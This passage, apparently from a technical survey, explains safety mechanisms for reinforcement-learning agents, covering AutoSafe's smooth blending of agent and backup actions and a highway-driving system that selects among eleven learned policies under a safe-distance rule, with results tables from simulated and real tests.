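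The share of runs with a collision fell from 70% to 0% for a simulated arm reaching past obstacles, but only from 65% to 41% in a large maze. The thresholds are fixed, but the same critic guides both the correction and the takeover, so all three steps miss any danger the critic misses.

Early correction can also be easier for people to accept. d'Oleire Uquillas, in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, describes a study by Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute in which 83 people drove in a racing simulator with no guardian, a guardian that intervened only at the last moment, or one that made small corrections early. The early guardian uses a learned estimate of the future safety margin. A fixed condition limits how fast this margin may shrink, and the guardian chooses the permitted action closest to the driver's.

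The guardian that made early corrections had close to zero failures and was at least as reliable as one that intervened only at the last moment. Drivers also felt more in control with early corrections, and the car moved more smoothly. The study used the same simulator in which the critic had learned, so the results do not cover unfamiliar conditions.

### AutoSafe

AutoSafe blends the actions of the agent and the backup policy instead of choosing between them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, designed it to solve a problem that a hard switch causes during training. Once the backup policy has control, the agent's proposal no longer affects what happens. Many different unsafe proposals lead to the same result, so the agent learns little about which of them were better. With AutoSafe, the executed action is

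a = (1 − λ) · a_agent + λ · a_backup

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the agent would steer at 0.4, the backup policy would steer at −0.2 and λ is 0.6, the system steers at 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The weight depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. The margin comes from a model of motion. Engineers combine the deviations from a resting state, such as a cart's position and a pole's tilt, into one number, which reaches its limit at the edge of the backup policy's recoverable set. The weight is then

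λ = (e^(p · (1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The sharpness p is the learned part. A network chooses it for each state, within fixed limits of 1 and 25:

| Safety margin m | λ with p = 1 | λ with p = 5 | λ with p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.000004 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a low p, the backup policy begins to influence the action early. With p = 25, AutoSafe behaves almost like a hard switch. Blending also reduces the random variation in the agent's actions by a factor of 1 − λ, so the agent experiments less near the boundary.

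At each step, the order of decisions is:

1. The fixed formula calculates the margin.
2. The agent proposes an action, and the network chooses p.
3. The formula for λ determines the blend.
4. If the margin is zero, the backup policy takes over completely, whatever p is.

In an unfamiliar state, the network may output a bad value of p. The backup policy may then start to act too early or too late, but the network can't prevent the full takeover at the boundary. The guarantee depends on the model behind the margin and the backup policy, and that model is a linear approximation of the real motion.

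Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated systems with five random seeds each. The hard switch in the table had the same backup policy and the same margin formula. The learned blend also mixed the two actions, but it chose the weight only to improve performance:

| Task | Measure | No guardian | Hard switch | Learned blend | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Return | 478.6 ± 2.4 | 384.5 ± 127.9 | 473.7 ± 2.4 | 477.7 ± 2.5 |
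| | Violations | 74.4 | 0 | 39.8 | 0 |
| Regulate blood glucose | Return | −155.0 ± 12.4 | −124.0 ± 4.1 | −384.1 ± 24.1 | −131.2 ± 3.7 |
| | Violations | 24.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fly a quadrotor to a goal | Return | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 17.5 ± 10.7 | 88.8 ± 198.1 | 740.8 ± 27.2 |
| | Violations | 2,437 | 50 | 47,150 | 0 |
| Walk a four-legged robot over rough ground | Return | 601.5 ± 330.5 | 1,880.5 ± 461.8 | 477.4 ± 296.2 | 2,015.2 ± 757.7 |
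| | Violations | 1,896 | 0.2 | 961 | 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations in any task. Its return was far higher than the hard switch's with the quadrotor, but the differences with the four-legged robot and the cart could be due to chance. The hard switch did slightly better at regulating glucose. Nothing forced the learned blend toward the backup policy near danger, and its poor safety record in three of the tasks suggests that the fixed formula matters.

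A further cart test helps explain the result. The task was to balance the pole at the centre or 0.1 or 0.2 metres away, but the backup policy always moved the cart toward the centre. With the hard switch and an off-centre target, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the agent's value estimates became unstable. With AutoSafe, the agent relied less and less on the backup policy, and it learned a higher p when the target was further away, which limited the backup policy's influence until the margin was small.

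A real cart also learned safely in three runs, making 50 decisions a second on a small onboard computer. Applying the method to a new system requires a usable model and a backup policy for that system. An overly cautious model would restrict what the agent can learn. When obstacles move, the safe region has to change during operation. Cao and colleagues tried this with the cart and the quadrotor by adjusting a region they had calculated in advance.

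### A safe-distance rule with eleven learned drivers

In AutoSafe, the backup policy is fixed and part of the switch is learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed switch to choose among eleven learned driving policies.

The car can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. A safe-distance formula, similar to that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes. A fixed table then determines which actions are allowed:

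| Gap ahead | Gap behind | Both gaps in the other lane | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | All four |
| Safe | Safe | Not safe | Speed up, hold, slow down |
| Safe | Too short | Safe | Speed up, hold, change lanes |
| Safe | Too short | Not safe | Speed up, hold |
| Too short | Safe | Safe | Slow down, change lanes |
| Too short | Safe | Not safe | Slow down |
| Too short | Too short | Safe | Change lanes |
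| Too short | Too short | Not safe | Hold |

The first network can choose any of the four actions. If the table forbids its choice, a second network chooses from the other three. If the table forbids that choice too, a third network chooses from the remaining two, and if that choice is also forbidden, the car takes the only action left. The eleven networks cover every set of two, three or four actions. In the last row of the table, no action is safe, and holding the speed is the least bad option.

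Yan and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, first in normal traffic and then with drivers who sometimes forced their way into the car's lane. The simpler fixed check used one network and took its next-best action after a rejection. In another comparison, a rule-based driver took over when the agent's behaviour was unsafe. The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision:

| Method | Two lanes, normal | Two lanes, forced changes | Merging, normal | Merging, forced changes | Exiting, normal | Exiting, forced changes |
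|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver takes over | 89.1% | 78.1% | 48.2% | 85.3% | 97.8% | 75.1% |
| Fixed check, one network | 100% | 38.0% | 100% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 66.6% |
| Same check with better lane-change rules | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 88.5% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| Eleven networks with the better rules | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% | 92.7% |

The simpler check was almost perfect in normal traffic but failed in most two-lane episodes with forced lane changes. Most of the gain in that test came from better hand-written rules, such as treating a vehicle near the lane line as being in both lanes. With these rules, the single network improved from 38.0% to 87.5%, and using eleven networks added another 5.4 points.

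The methods had also been trained with forced lane changes, so these conditions were harder but familiar. The car's speed limit was 10 metres per second, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every vehicle. Even so, the full system crashed in about 7% of the two-lane episodes with forced changes, where a safe-distance rule can't stop another driver from pulling into the gap.
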